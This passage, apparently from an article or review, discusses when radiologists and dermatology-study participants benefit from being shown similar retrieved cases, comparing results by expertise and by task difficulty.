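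To benefit from seeing similar cases, a person needs to know enough to compare them but not so much that they already know the answer. A radiologist who has never seen a particular eye tumour can still compare two scans, just as an English speaker can compare two Kannada digits. In Böttcher and colleagues' study, an experienced radiologist considered the retrieved cases relevant to 27 of 28 diagnoses, while the trainees did so for only about half of theirs, perhaps because they found the cases harder to interpret. In the eye study, radiologists with no experience of such scans improved from 52% to 77% with the tool, but so few of them took part that the difference was not statistically significant.

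Differences between the tasks may explain why the results for skin and eyes differed. Participants in the skin study chose among seven diagnoses and took under six seconds without help, so similar images tripled their time and added little new information. The radiologists faced 20 diseases, many of which they had seldom or never seen, and already spent more than five minutes on a scan when they had to search for reference images themselves.
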